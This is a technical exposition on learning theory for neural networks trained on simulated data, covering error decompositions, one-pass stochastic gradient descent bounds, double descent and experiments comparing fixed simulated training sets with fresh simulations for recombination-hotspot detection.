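For some throwing distance, say, the posterior might have two equally likely peaks, at 35 and 55 degrees, each normal with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best normal distribution is centred on 45 degrees, where the posterior density is practically zero, and has a standard deviation of about 10 degrees. Its excess log loss is

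$$\tfrac12\log\frac{10^2+2^2}{2^2} - \log 2 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats},$$

roughly ten times the cost of doubling the variance in the running example. More neurons or more simulations would not reduce it.

Chan and colleagues ran into this limit when they estimated the intensity of recombination hotspots, a number between 1 and 100. Their network first output a log-normal distribution, which has one peak and a long right tail. The rank correlation between the true values and the means of the predicted posteriors was 0.697 across 500 equally spaced test intensities. It rose to 0.782 when the network output a mixture of ten normal distributions instead.

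Part of the improvement could come from how log loss fits a log-normal distribution. The best fit matches the mean and variance of the logarithm of the intensity, so the mean of the fitted distribution can be wrong even after perfect training. The comparison does not isolate approximation error, because the two networks may also have differed in how well they trained. The log-normal network had shown little sign of a problem in another test, where its 95% intervals contained the true intensity 97% of the time.

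A network can avoid the limit by producing samples. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (Chen, Guo and Shen, 2026) studies networks that take the data and a random number as inputs and return one draw of the unknown quantity. For any conditional distribution, some function of this kind reproduces it exactly, so the output family no longer restricts the result, though the network must still be large enough to approximate that function. The loss, the energy score, is an average over the network's random inputs, and training estimates it from a limited number of draws, which adds a new error. The paper therefore splits the excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer into approximation error, stochastic error and Monte Carlo error.

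Information can also disappear before it reaches the output. Networks for simulated data often have two parts, a summary network that compresses a dataset $x$ into a short list of numbers $s(x)$, and an inference network that turns this list into a distribution. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, give the cost of a poor summary under log loss. Even if the inference network is perfect, the excess risk is

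$$I(\theta; x) - I(\theta; s(x)),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in entropy of $\theta$ from learning the other quantity. This is the difference between two Bayes risks, the average entropy of $\theta$ given $s(x)$ and the average entropy given $x$.

In the running example, suppose that the summary keeps only the absolute value of $x$. Observations of 2 and −2 then give the same summary, the best guess is always 0, and the excess risk under squared loss is 0.5, the same as with no data. If the summary keeps only the sign, the best guess is 0.56 for positive observations and −0.56 for negative ones, and the excess risk is 0.18.

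Chan and colleagues built a partly fixed summary into their network. It computes several features of each individual's DNA sequence, then averages the highest tenth of each feature's values across individuals. This lets the same network work for samples of other sizes, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when the number of individuals was between about a tenth and 20 times the number in training. But the averaging can lose information. For example, a feature equal to 1 for carriers of some variant and 0 for everyone else has an average of 1 whether 30 or 150 of 198 individuals carry the variant. Other features can recover some of the lost information, but widening the layers after the averaging step cannot.

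### Bounding the estimation error

As Bach (2020) does in *Learning theory from first principles*, write $g$ for the best network in the class, then add and subtract the empirical risks of $g$ and of the empirical risk minimizer $\hat f$:

$$R(\hat f) - R(g) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(\hat f) - \hat R_n(g)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(g) - R(g)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no network in the class has a lower empirical risk than $\hat f$. Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap between population and empirical risk anywhere in the class, so

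$$R(\hat f) - R(g) \le 2 \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \big|R(f) - \hat R_n(f)\big|.$$

The largest gap over the class is needed because $\hat f$ depends on the examples, and nobody knows beforehand which network it will be.

For a class with finitely many predictors, Petersen and Zech bound this gap with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its mean. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

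$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of predictors. With 1,000 predictors, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.073. With a million predictors it is 0.094. The class is a thousand times larger, but the bound is only 29% higher, because the size of the class enters through its logarithm.

A network class contains infinitely many functions, but if the weights are bounded, a finite set of networks comes close to all of them. Rounding each of the $d$ weights to one of $K$ values leaves $K^d$ networks. The logarithm of this number is $d\log K$, so the gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If most weights are zero, only the nonzero ones count. Chen, Guo and Shen show that the logarithm of the number of networks needed is at most about the number of nonzero weights times a factor that grows logarithmically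 with the layer widths and roughly linearly with the depth.

The rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ is often too pessimistic, because the two outer brackets partly cancel. When $\hat f$ and $g$ make similar predictions, their losses on each example are also similar, so an unusually hard set of examples raises both empirical risks by similar amounts. If the loss is squared, the labels are bounded and the class contains the best predictor, the variance of the difference between the two losses is at most proportional to the excess risk $e$ of $\hat f$. The random error in comparing the two networks is then of order $\sqrt{e\,d/n}$. Since $\hat f$ minimizes the empirical risk, $e$ cannot be much larger than this error, and dividing by $\sqrt e$ and squaring shows that $e$ is at most of order $d/n$. This is why Bottou and Bousquet let the exponent $\alpha$ range from $\tfrac12$ to 1.

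The running example can be solved exactly. Fit the slope $a$ to $n$ simulated pairs by least squares. For given observations, the slope is $\tfrac12$ on average and has variance $\tfrac12/\sum x_i^2$. The excess risk is $2(a-\tfrac12)^2$, so its average is the mean of $1/\sum x_i^2$. Each $x_i$ is normal with variance 2, and the mean works out as

$$\frac{0.5}{n-2}.$$

The average excess risk is 0.0625 with 10 simulations and 0.0051 with 100, about 12 times smaller. A $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate would have made it only about 3 times smaller. With one or two simulations the average is infinite, because all of the observations can be so close to zero that the estimated slope is far from the true one.

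### Choosing the size of the network

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined the two errors for networks with one hidden layer, $W$ neurons and $D$ inputs. The labels are bounded, and training minimizes the squared error over networks with limited weights or with a penalty on complexity. Apart from constant factors, the average excess risk is at most

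$$\frac{C_f^2}{W} + \frac{WD}{n}\log n.$$

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the estimation error, which has the form $d/n$ because such a network has about $WD$ weights. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at about $W = C_f\sqrt{n/(D\log n)}$. It is then of order $C_f\sqrt{(D/n)\log n}$.

With 10 inputs, $C_f = 1$ and constants ignored, the best width for 10,000 simulations is about 10 neurons, and the approximation and estimation terms are each about 0.1. For a million simulations, the best width is about 85 neurons and each term is about 0.012. If the network stayed at 10 neurons, a million simulations would reduce the estimation term to about 0.001, but the approximation term would still be about 0.1. Beyond some point, more simulations therefore help little unless the network also grows.

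### Theory and experiment for simulated data

Rödder and colleagues extend this analysis to simulators. In their setting, each simulated dataset consists of $m$ independent observations made with the same parameter, so more observations also lower the Bayes risk. They keep the conditions on the parameter range, the posterior mean and the data, and add a limit on the weights that loosens as the number of simulations grows. They prove that if the network and the number of simulations grow fast enough with $m$, the population risk of the empirical risk minimizer, including the Bayes risk, converges to zero. They check the conditions for several models of spatial data and extreme events. The result holds on average over the prior, and it is an open question when it also holds at one fixed parameter value.

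The proof can require the number of simulations to grow very fast. To control the estimation error, it divides the space of datasets and parameters into cells so small that the loss hardly changes within any of them, and the resulting bound is useful only if there are many more simulations than cells. A dataset of 10 observations with 5 numbers each has 50 coordinates, and dividing each coordinate in two already gives more than $10^{15}$ cells. To match the Bayes estimator in the limit, it is enough for the number of simulations to grow faster than $\eta^{-Km^2}$, where $\eta$ is the target for the approximation error and $K$ is a large constant. Even with $K=1$, a target of 0.1 and $m=10$ observations would give $10^{100}$ simulations.

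Their experiments needed far fewer. The simulator was the five-dimensional model of extreme values, with one parameter drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and from 1 to 10 observations per dataset. A slow sampling algorithm can compute the posterior mean in this model, so they could compare the networks' risk directly with the Bayes risk. After a search over many architectures with 10,000 simulations, the best network had about the same risk as the posterior mean for every number of observations, so the approximation error was small in this problem.

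With 100 simulations, the networks overfitted, and they did so more when each dataset had more observations. More observations should make the parameter easier to estimate, but they also give the network more inputs and so more ways to fit chance patterns. With 1,000 simulations, some overfitting remained without regularization. As the number of simulations increased further, the risks on the training data and on new data both approached that of the best network, which was close to the Bayes risk. The parameter was a single number, so the experiment gives little evidence about how many simulations a harder problem needs.

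### More weights than examples

Suppose that a network has a million weights and trains on 10,000 simulations. Then $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 10, which makes the bound useless if the parameter and the predictions are between 0 and 1, because the squared loss is then never above 1. A sharper proof would not help, because the bound has to hold for every network in the class, and the gap between empirical and population risk really is large for some of them. One is the bad network that Mücke and Steinwart constructed, which fits every training example. In the running example it has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 2.5 however many examples there are, as long as the architecture is large enough to represent it.

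The alternative is to study the particular network that gradient descent finds. This is easiest for linear predictors. With more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero weights converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

To see the effect, add useless inputs to the running example. The simulator now returns $x$ together with $d-1$ columns of pure noise, each with the same variance as $x$, and a linear predictor has one weight for each column. With 100 simulations, the average excess risk can be calculated exactly:

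| Number of weights $d$ | 1 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess risk | 0.005 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The risk rises steeply as the number of weights approaches the number of examples, and at exactly 100 weights the average is infinite. At that point there is only one perfect fit, and it usually needs enormous weights to reproduce the noise in the labels. With more columns there are many perfect fits, the smallest of which has modest weights, and the risk falls again. This pattern is called double descent. The risk can still be high after the second descent. Here it approaches 0.5, the excess risk of always guessing 0, because the weight on the one useful column shrinks towards zero.

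In other problems, a predictor can fit noisy labels perfectly and still come close to the Bayes risk, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that this happens for networks with one hidden layer of neurons $\max(0,t)$. They compare two copies of the network trained for the same length of time, one on the $n$ examples and the other, which exists only in the proof, on the population risk. If the two copies stay close and the second comes close to the best predictor, so does the first. This argument needs no bound over the whole class of networks, so it does not get worse as the number of weights grows. They show that, for any target, with enough examples, enough input variables and a wide enough network, there is a training time at which both the empirical risk and the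 excess risk are below the target.

The best predictor can be any bounded function, but the other conditions are restrictive. The inputs must be uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the network must be so wide that each weight hardly moves from its random starting value. Critics object that a network in this regime does not learn useful features of the data, and Park and colleagues share this concern. They describe the evidence for regression outside this regime as empirical or fragmentary. The input dimension must also grow, though only logarithmically, and there are many negative results for fixed dimension. Learning theorists distinguish benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where the excess risk converges to a positive value as the number of examples grows, and catastrophic overfitting, where it grows without limit.

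A simulator with one or two outputs is in the fixed-dimension case, so its user has little reason to expect benign overfitting. The labels are also noisy because each is a single draw from the posterior, and a network that fits them perfectly reproduces all of this noise.

### Functions that are easy to represent and hard to learn

A small approximation error does not guarantee that a reasonable number of examples is enough. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, considered all functions of $D$ inputs that networks with $W$ weights can approximate to within $W^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is large, small networks represent these functions very well. They asked how many function values any algorithm needs to learn every function in the class, whether or not it trains a network.

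If the error has to be below $\varepsilon$ at every input, the number of examples needed is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-D}$, however large $\alpha$ is. With 10 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 10 billion examples. So many are needed because a small network can represent a narrow spike almost anywhere. An algorithm that is given no function value inside the spike cannot detect it, and covering the input space takes exponentially many examples. The theorem holds for all networks with at least three layers, and Grohs and Voigtlaender add that penalties on large weights do not help. The theorem assumes exact function values, so a simulator's noisy labels cannot make the task easier.

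The result concerns the hardest functions in the class, when we know only that networks approximate the function well. It can change if we know more. For example, if the function is smooth in the classical sense, algorithms can learn it from examples as fast as polynomials can approximate it, though this is still slow when the function has many inputs.

The average squared error that defines excess risk can fall much faster than the error guaranteed at every dataset. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that for large $\alpha$ some algorithm reaches a root mean squared error of nearly $n^{-1/2}$ from $n$ examples, whatever the number of inputs, which is an excess risk of nearly $1/n$. They do not show that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a root mean squared error below order $n^{-3/2}$. For a simulator with 10 outputs, a billion runs could in principle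 make the average error very low, while the error guaranteed at every dataset would still be around 0.13, ignoring constants. A spike that no simulation has hit barely affects the average, but a scientist whose one real observation falls inside it will get a wrong answer.

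## Why single-use simulated data removes overfitting

The bounds on estimation error in the previous section had to hold for every network in the class, because the empirical risk minimizer depends on the examples used to choose it. With a simulator, every gradient step can use newly simulated examples. These examples had no influence on the current weights, so the loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the network's population risk.

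### One batch for each step

The simulation-on-the-fly of Chan and colleagues is stochastic gradient descent without epochs. Training repeats four operations:

1. Draw $B$ parameter values $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once at each value, which gives $B$ pairs $(x, \theta)$.
3. Compute the average loss of the current network on these pairs, and use its gradient for one update of the weights.
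4. Discard the pairs.

After $K$ rounds, the run has used $N = BK$ pairs, each once. Chan and colleagues updated the weights with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and lowered the step size by 10% every 10,000 minibatches.

Running the simulator before training is equivalent to running it during training, because a million stored pairs, each used once in an order that does not depend on their contents, have the same distribution as a million new ones. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) makes this point about ordinary datasets. Its single-pass experiment used 581,012 stored observations in minibatches of 256, so it had to end after about 2,270 steps. With a simulator, training can continue as long as computing time allows.

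The draws must be independent. If two copies of the simulator start from the same random seed, they produce identical pairs, and training uses every pair twice without anyone noticing.

### Why the gradient is unbiased

Let $u_k$ be the weights just before step $k$, and write $R(u)$ for the population risk of the network with weights $u$. The weights $u_k$ depend on the starting weights and on batches 1 to $k-1$. Batch $k$ is independent of all of these, so it is independent of $u_k$. Given $u_k$, the network is therefore a predictor fixed in advance, and its average loss on the new batch equals its population risk:

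$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(f_{u_k}(x_i), \theta_i\big) \,\Big|\, u_k\right] = R(u_k).$$

The same holds for the gradient. The average gradient over all possible batches is the gradient of the average loss, provided that the gradients are not too large on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[G_k \mid u_k] = \nabla R(u_k).$$

Each step therefore follows the gradient of the population risk plus noise that averages to zero. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remark that after $t$ steps the algorithm has used only $t$ examples and yet directly optimizes the population loss. The argument does not require a convex loss, a small network or many examples, so it holds even at the tenth step of training a network with a million weights.

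The loss on each new batch is also an unbiased test score. Training already computes it to get the gradient, so a run needs no separate test set to measure performance on new simulations. At the best slope in the running example, the squared error on one pair has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the loss on a batch of 50 has a standard deviation of about 0.1. To detect an excess risk of 0.005, one might average over 1,600 batches (80,000 pairs), which gives a standard error of 0.0025. The weights change during those 1,600 steps, so this average estimates the mean risk over the steps, not the risk of the final network. Reporting the lowest batch loss in the run would give a biased score, because it selects batches whose loss is low by chance.

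### What a second use of an example changes

If step $k$ reuses a pair from an earlier step, neither equation holds, because the weights $u_k$ already depend on that pair.

The running example shows the size of the effect. From here on, it is convenient to take the gradient of half the squared loss, which is $x(ax - \theta)$. This removes a factor of 2, and a step size of $\eta$ now does what $\eta/2$ did in the earlier sections. Start from $a = 0$ and take one step on a single pair. The new slope is $\eta x\theta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the averages over all possible pairs are:

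| | Loss on this pair | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After the update | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Before the update, the loss on the training pair and the population risk agree on average. After a step of size $\eta$, the loss on that same pair averages $1 - 8\eta + 36\eta^2$, while the population risk averages $1 - 2\eta + 8\eta^2$. The loss on the used pair therefore underestimates the risk on average when $0 < \eta < 3/14$.

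The gradient has the same problem. At the new slope, the gradient of the population risk averages −0.8, but the gradient from the used pair averages −0.4, because the first update has already removed part of the error on that pair, including part that came from noise in its label. A second step on the same pair therefore moves the slope, on average, a shorter distance towards the best value than a step on a new pair would, and it partly fits the noise again.

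One repeated pair in a million does little harm, but the bias grows as repeats become more common. According to Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, training on pairs picked at random from $n$ stored ones starts to differ from training on fresh pairs at roughly $n$ steps.

The loss on used examples can also be higher than the population risk. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies linear predictors with one informative input and many irrelevant ones. Suppose the informative input has variance 100, there are 1,000 irrelevant inputs with variance 1, and the label is the informative input divided by 10. Suppose also that the only training example has label 1 and typical irrelevant inputs. One gradient step from zero, with the best step size, gives a population risk of 0.09, compared with 1 for always guessing zero. On the training example itself, the same predictor returns 10 instead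 of 1, a squared error of 81.

This happens because the weights after one step are a multiple of the training input, and nearly all of that input consists of irrelevant values. On the training example, each irrelevant value has the same sign as its weight, so all their contributions add up. On a new example they mostly cancel. Ranade and Sahai prove that this persists with more examples. Over a range of sample sizes, every combination of the training inputs that predicts new data well fits the training data worse than always guessing zero. One pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large constant step finds such a predictor. The generalization gap is then large and negative, which is the opposite of overfitting. Judged by its loss on past examples, the run would appear to have failed. The loss on each fresh example before its update equals, on average, the current predictor's loss on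 new data.

### The bound for one pass

Unbiased gradients lead to a bound on excess risk when the loss is convex in the weights. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof, and the proof for average risk is short. Assume that no gradient is longer than $M$ and that the weights stay in a convex region of diameter at most $D$. If a step leaves the region, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point in it.

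Write $L_k(u)$ for the loss of weights $u$ on the example used at step $k$, and let the step size be a constant $h$. For any fixed weights $u$ in the region, expanding the square gives

$$\|u_{k+1} - u\|^2 \le \|u_k - u\|^2 - 2h\, G_k \cdot (u_k - u) + h^2 M^2.$$

By convexity, $G_k \cdot (u_k - u)$ is at least $L_k(u_k) - L_k(u)$. Substitute this, sum over all $N$ steps and divide by $2hN$. The squared distances cancel between consecutive steps, apart from the starting distance and a final term that only helps:

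$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \big[L_k(u_k) - L_k(u)\big] \le \frac{D^2}{2hN} + \frac{hM^2}{2}.$$

The step size $h = D/(M\sqrt N)$ makes the right side equal to $MD/\sqrt N$.

So far the proof has used no probability at all. The inequality holds for any sequence of examples, including one that repeats itself. Fresh data matters only in the next step. Let $u^*$ be the best weights in the region and average over the draws. Since example $k$ is new, the average of $L_k(u_k)$ is the average of $R(u_k)$, and the average of $L_k(u^*)$ is $R(u^*)$. The average risk along the run is therefore at most $R(u^*) + MD/\sqrt N$. For a convex loss, the mean $\bar u$ of all the weights $u_1, \dots, u_N$ does at least as well as this average, so

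$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(\bar u)] - R(u^*) \le \frac{MD}{\sqrt N}.$$

On a second pass, $L_k(u_k)$ is the loss on an example that has already affected $u_k$, so we cannot replace it with the population risk. This is why *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) limits its single-pass theorem to at most $n$ steps for $n$ examples.

The bound holds on average over runs, and Avetisyan and colleagues also show that a single run stays within about 3.5 times $MD/\sqrt N$ with 95% probability. If every loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, step sizes proportional to $1/k$ improve the rate to $\log N / N$. Without that curvature, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $1/\sqrt N$.

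The bound does not include the number of weights, although $M$ and $D$ may grow with it. A guarantee that covers every empirical risk minimizer does depend on the number of weights, $d$. For convex losses with $M$ and the size of the region set to 1, Avetisyan and colleagues report that such a guarantee needs about $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ examples for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms, and that this cannot be improved. One pass needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With 10,000 weights and a target excess risk of 0.1, the minimizer needs about 100,000 examples in the worst case and one pass needs about 100, ignoring constants.

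In practice, training usually returns the last weights, not the average of the weights over all steps. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that the last weights can do nearly as well as the average when the losses are smooth and convex. With a well-chosen constant step size, their excess risk after $N$ steps is of order $1/N + \sigma_*/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma_*$ is the standard deviation of the gradient at the best weights. For simulated pairs, $\sigma_*$ is rarely zero because the labels are noisy.

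Neither bound covers neural networks, because their risk is not convex in the weights, but the gradient is still unbiased. Some theory exists for this non-convex case. According to Fan and Wang (2026), *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, theorists now understand precisely how one-pass training lowers the population risk in a broad range of high-dimensional problems, but know much less about repeated passes.

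### A second pass at the same step size

The proof for one pass stops working when examples repeat, but this alone does not show that repeating them does damage. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that it can. With $n$ examples and a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, one pass brings the excess risk down to order $1/\sqrt n$. They construct a convex problem in which one more pass at the same step size raises it, with probability at least one half, to a constant that does not shrink as $n$ grows. More generally, the worst-case excess risk after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, from the end of the second pass onwards, is of order

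$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T,$$

up to a maximum of order 1. At $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ and $T = 2n$, the second term is $\sqrt 2$, whatever the value of $n$.

In this construction, each example is a random subset of more than $2^n$ directions in weight space, and contains each direction with probability one half. The loss on an example is high if the weights point along any direction in it. With this many directions, there is a good chance that at least one appears in none of the $n$ training examples. Moving the weights along that direction doesn't raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

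Vansover-Hager and colleagues design the loss so that its gradients store the examples in the weights during the first pass, then push the weights along the missing direction during the second. This push cannot work during the first pass, because a direction that is missing so far belongs to the next fresh example half of the time, and the mistake would show up in the loss on that example. After the first pass, no new examples arrive. Picking training examples at random can cause the same damage once training has picked nearly all of them, after about $n \log n$ steps.

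The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't predict what happens in a typical run. The loss is artificial and has kinks, and the constant in the main part of the proof is only about 0.00004 on a problem whose losses are of order 1. The theorem shows that the excess risk stops falling as $n$ grows, not that it jumps to a large value. The construction also needs more than 500 weights per example, which is common for neural networks, but their losses are not convex.

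The step size matters as much as the number of passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues' upper bound implies that $n$ passes with a step size of $n^{-3/2}$ again reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 examples, that is 1,000 passes with steps 1,000 times smaller than for a single pass. For another class of convex problems, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves that any number of passes can reach the optimal rate if the step size is inversely proportional to the number of passes.

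A second pass can also help. In the running example, one pass over 100 stored pairs with $\eta = 0.01$ leaves an average excess risk of 0.0146, mostly because the slope has not yet reached ½. A second pass in the same order lowers it to about 0.007. For linear regression in general, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that a single pass can be worse than many passes by a factor proportional to the condition number. This is a reason to reuse simulations when they are slow to run, but with a fast simulator, 100 new pairs are better than a second pass over the old ones.

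### Two ways to count the same error

After one pass over $N$ fresh pairs, the trained network $\tilde f$ still has some excess risk $R(\tilde f) - R_{\mathcal F}$ over the best network in its class. Whether any of this is estimation error depends on the reference used to define estimation error.

The three-term split uses the empirical risk minimizer $\hat f_N$ on all $N$ pairs that the run drew as its reference. Chan and colleagues follow this convention, under which the estimation error is small but not zero when $N$ is large. A run that stops after 100 pairs has the estimation error of a 100-pair training set, even if it used each pair only once.

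The alternative is to leave $\hat f_N$ out of the decomposition. One-pass training minimizes the population risk directly, using noisy gradients, and never has a fixed empirical risk to minimize. This decomposition then has no estimation error term, and all of $R(\tilde f) - R_{\mathcal F}$ is optimization error, including the noise from drawing only $N$ pairs.

A constant predictor shows that the two accounts differ only in what they call the error. Suppose that the network ignores $x$ and always returns a constant $c$. In the running example the best constant is 0. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that, for this kind of problem, stochastic gradient descent with a step size of $1/k$ at step $k$ (for half the squared loss) computes the running average of the labels. After $N$ draws, $c$ is exactly the empirical risk minimizer, and its average excess risk over the best constant is $1/N$.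 If optimization error is measured relative to the empirical risk minimizer, it is zero and the estimation error is $1/N$. If training is instead treated as minimizing the population risk directly, all of the $1/N$ is optimization error and there is no estimation error.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) analyses one pass over $m$ examples for linear predictors of limited size in two ways, as approximate minimization of the empirical risk and as direct minimization of the population risk. Both analyses give a bound of order $1/\sqrt m$. Bottou and Bousquet had already remarked that their rate for stochastic gradient descent, which does not depend on the number of stored examples, is itself a kind of generalization bound.

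However, the split against the minimizer can be misleading when there are many weights. Vansover-Hager and colleagues construct a second problem in which one pass at the usual step size reaches a low population risk, but its empirical risk stays above the minimum by a constant. The optimization error measured on the empirical risk is then large, and a negative generalization gap of about the same size offsets it. The upper bound of Chen and colleagues is the sum of the empirical optimization error and a limit on the generalization gap, so for this problem it is at least a constant, although the true excess risk tends to zero. The one-pass proof above avoids this by measuring error directly on the population risk.

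When each pair is used only once, the training loss computed before each update is no longer biased downward, and there is no fixed set for the weights to keep fitting. With 100 stored pairs, longer training in the running example leads to the minimizer for those pairs, which has an average excess risk of 0.0051, and cannot reduce the risk further. Fresh pairs remove this limit, but the finite number of draws still leaves an error, and the step size determines how large it is.

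### The floor under a constant step

In the running example, this error can be calculated exactly. Write $\theta = x/2 + e$, where $e$ is the part of the label that nobody can predict from $x$. It has mean zero and variance ½. If $\delta = a - \tfrac12$ is the error of the slope, one step on a fresh pair changes it to

$$\delta' = (1 - \eta x^2)\,\delta + \eta x e.$$

The first term shrinks the old error, and the second adds new noise from the label. Square both sides and average over the new pair. The cross term vanishes because $e$ averages to zero whatever $x$ and $\delta$ are. Since $x^2$ averages 2 and $x^4$ averages 12,

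$$\mathbb{E}[\delta'^2] = (1 - 4\eta + 12\eta^2)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] + \eta^2.$$

For any $\eta$ below 1/3, this settles where the shrinkage balances the noise, at $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \eta/(4 - 12\eta)$. The excess risk is twice the squared error of the slope, so it settles at

$$\frac{\eta}{2 - 6\eta}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$, this floor is 0.0052, which the run reaches after about 200 steps. An exact fit to 100 simulations has about the same excess risk, 0.0051. Drawing more pairs does not lower the floor, because each update slightly reduces the influence of earlier pairs on the slope. The slope therefore depends mainly on the last hundred or so pairs.

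Shrinking the step removes the floor. The table compares the constant step with $\eta_k = 1/(2k + 10)$ at step $k$. Both runs start from $a = 0$ and use one fresh pair per step. The figures are average excess risks:

| Pairs used | Exact fit to all pairs | Constant step 0.01 | Shrinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0146 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.0052 | 0.00052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0052 | 0.0000005 |

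The exact fit's excess risk relative to the minimizer is the estimation error, and the rest of each entry is optimization error. With the constant step and 1,000 pairs, the estimation error is 0.0005 and the optimization error is 0.0047. With a million pairs, almost all of the 0.0052 is optimization error. With the shrinking step, a single pass over a million pairs is almost as accurate as an exact fit to them, without storing any of them.

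Larger batches lower the floor but do not remove it. With 50 pairs per step and $\eta = 0.01$, the floor falls to about 0.0001. Averaging the weights over the run, as in the bound for one pass, removes it. If the step stays at 0.01 and training returns the mean of all the slopes, the excess risk after a million steps is about 0.0000005, about 2% above that of the exact fit.

The step size must not shrink too fast either. If it starts at 0.01 and falls by 10% at every update, all the step sizes add up to only 0.1. The slope then stalls at about 0.09 on average, and the excess risk stays near 0.34 no matter how many pairs we simulate.

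## Experiments that compare fixed training sets with fresh data

The one-pass bounds do not cover neural networks, so most of the evidence about these networks comes from experiments. These experiments usually train the same architecture twice with the same optimizer and number of gradient steps, once on minibatches from a stored set and once on new examples drawn for every step.

### Recombination hotspots

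Chan and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 with their network for finding recombination hotspots. They defined a hotspot as a window of DNA whose middle 2,000 letters have an average recombination rate more than ten times that of either 13,000-letter flank and more than ten times the genome-wide median. The first condition excludes broad regions of high recombination, and the second excludes small spikes in regions where almost no recombination occurs.

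A coin flip determines whether the simulated window contains a hotspot. The simulator then picks a matching recombination map from published human data and simulates the DNA of 198 individuals. The network receives a table with one row per individual and one column for each of 20 sites where people's DNA varies, along with the distances between the sites. The label is whether the window contains a hotspot, and the network returns the probability that it does.

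The rows have no natural order, and 198 rows can be arranged in about $10^{370}$ ways. The top-tenth average described earlier is the same for every arrangement. Chan and colleagues also tried networks that processed several rows together and had to learn from the data that the order is irrelevant. These networks were less accurate and took longer per batch.

In their main comparison, Chan and colleagues trained one network on a fixed set of 10,000 simulated windows and another on new windows at every step. Each network trained on 20,000 batches of 50, which amounted to 100 passes over the fixed set or a single pass over a million different windows. They repeated both runs 20 times and measured the log loss on the same 5,000 test windows.

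The networks trained on the fixed set had a higher average test loss, and their losses varied more between repeats. Chan and colleagues call these differences higher "bias" and "variance", but they mean the average and the spread of the test loss, not the two terms of the bias–variance decomposition. They attribute the higher average to estimation error and the larger spread to poor local minima of the empirical risk. The experiment does not show that local minima caused the larger spread. If each repeat used a different set of 10,000 windows, the losses would vary even without any local minima, just as the best slope in the running example varies from one set of pairs to another.

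They then tested calibration on 25,000 new windows, grouped into bins by predicted probability. If a network is calibrated, about 70% of the windows with predictions near 70% are hotspots. With ten equally full bins, chance would move each fraction by about one percentage point at most, so the test can detect fairly small errors. The network trained on fresh windows was much better calibrated than the one trained on the fixed set, and its calibration improved between 20,000 and 60,000 batches. The fixed-set network was still poorly calibrated after 60,000 batches, or 300 passes through the set.

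A network that already classifies every example in a fixed training set correctly can keep lowering its training loss by moving its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of the windows in a group are hotspots. Predicting 0.8 for each of them gives an average log loss of 0.50, and predicting 0.99 gives 0.93, although both predictions lead to the same yes-or-no answer. If each training step uses new windows, this overconfidence raises the loss at the next step.

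Chan and colleagues also tried dropout with fresh data. It made almost no difference to test accuracy or lowered it slightly, as expected if there is no overfitting to prevent.

The experiment tests only one size of fixed set, 10,000 windows. A stored set of a million windows, each used once, would be equivalent to the fresh run, so the disadvantage must disappear somewhere between 10,000 and a million. A set of 100,000 windows used ten times each might have done almost as well as fresh data, or much worse. Both runs continued for the full 20,000 batches, whereas someone with only 10,000 simulations would normally stop when the loss on held-out simulations began to rise.

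The two runs also differ in computing time. The network reached 90% accuracy in fewer than 2,000 batches. This took about half an hour on a 64-core machine, most of it spent on simulation. At that pace, with batches of 50, simulating a million windows takes about five hours, and simulating 10,000 takes about three minutes.

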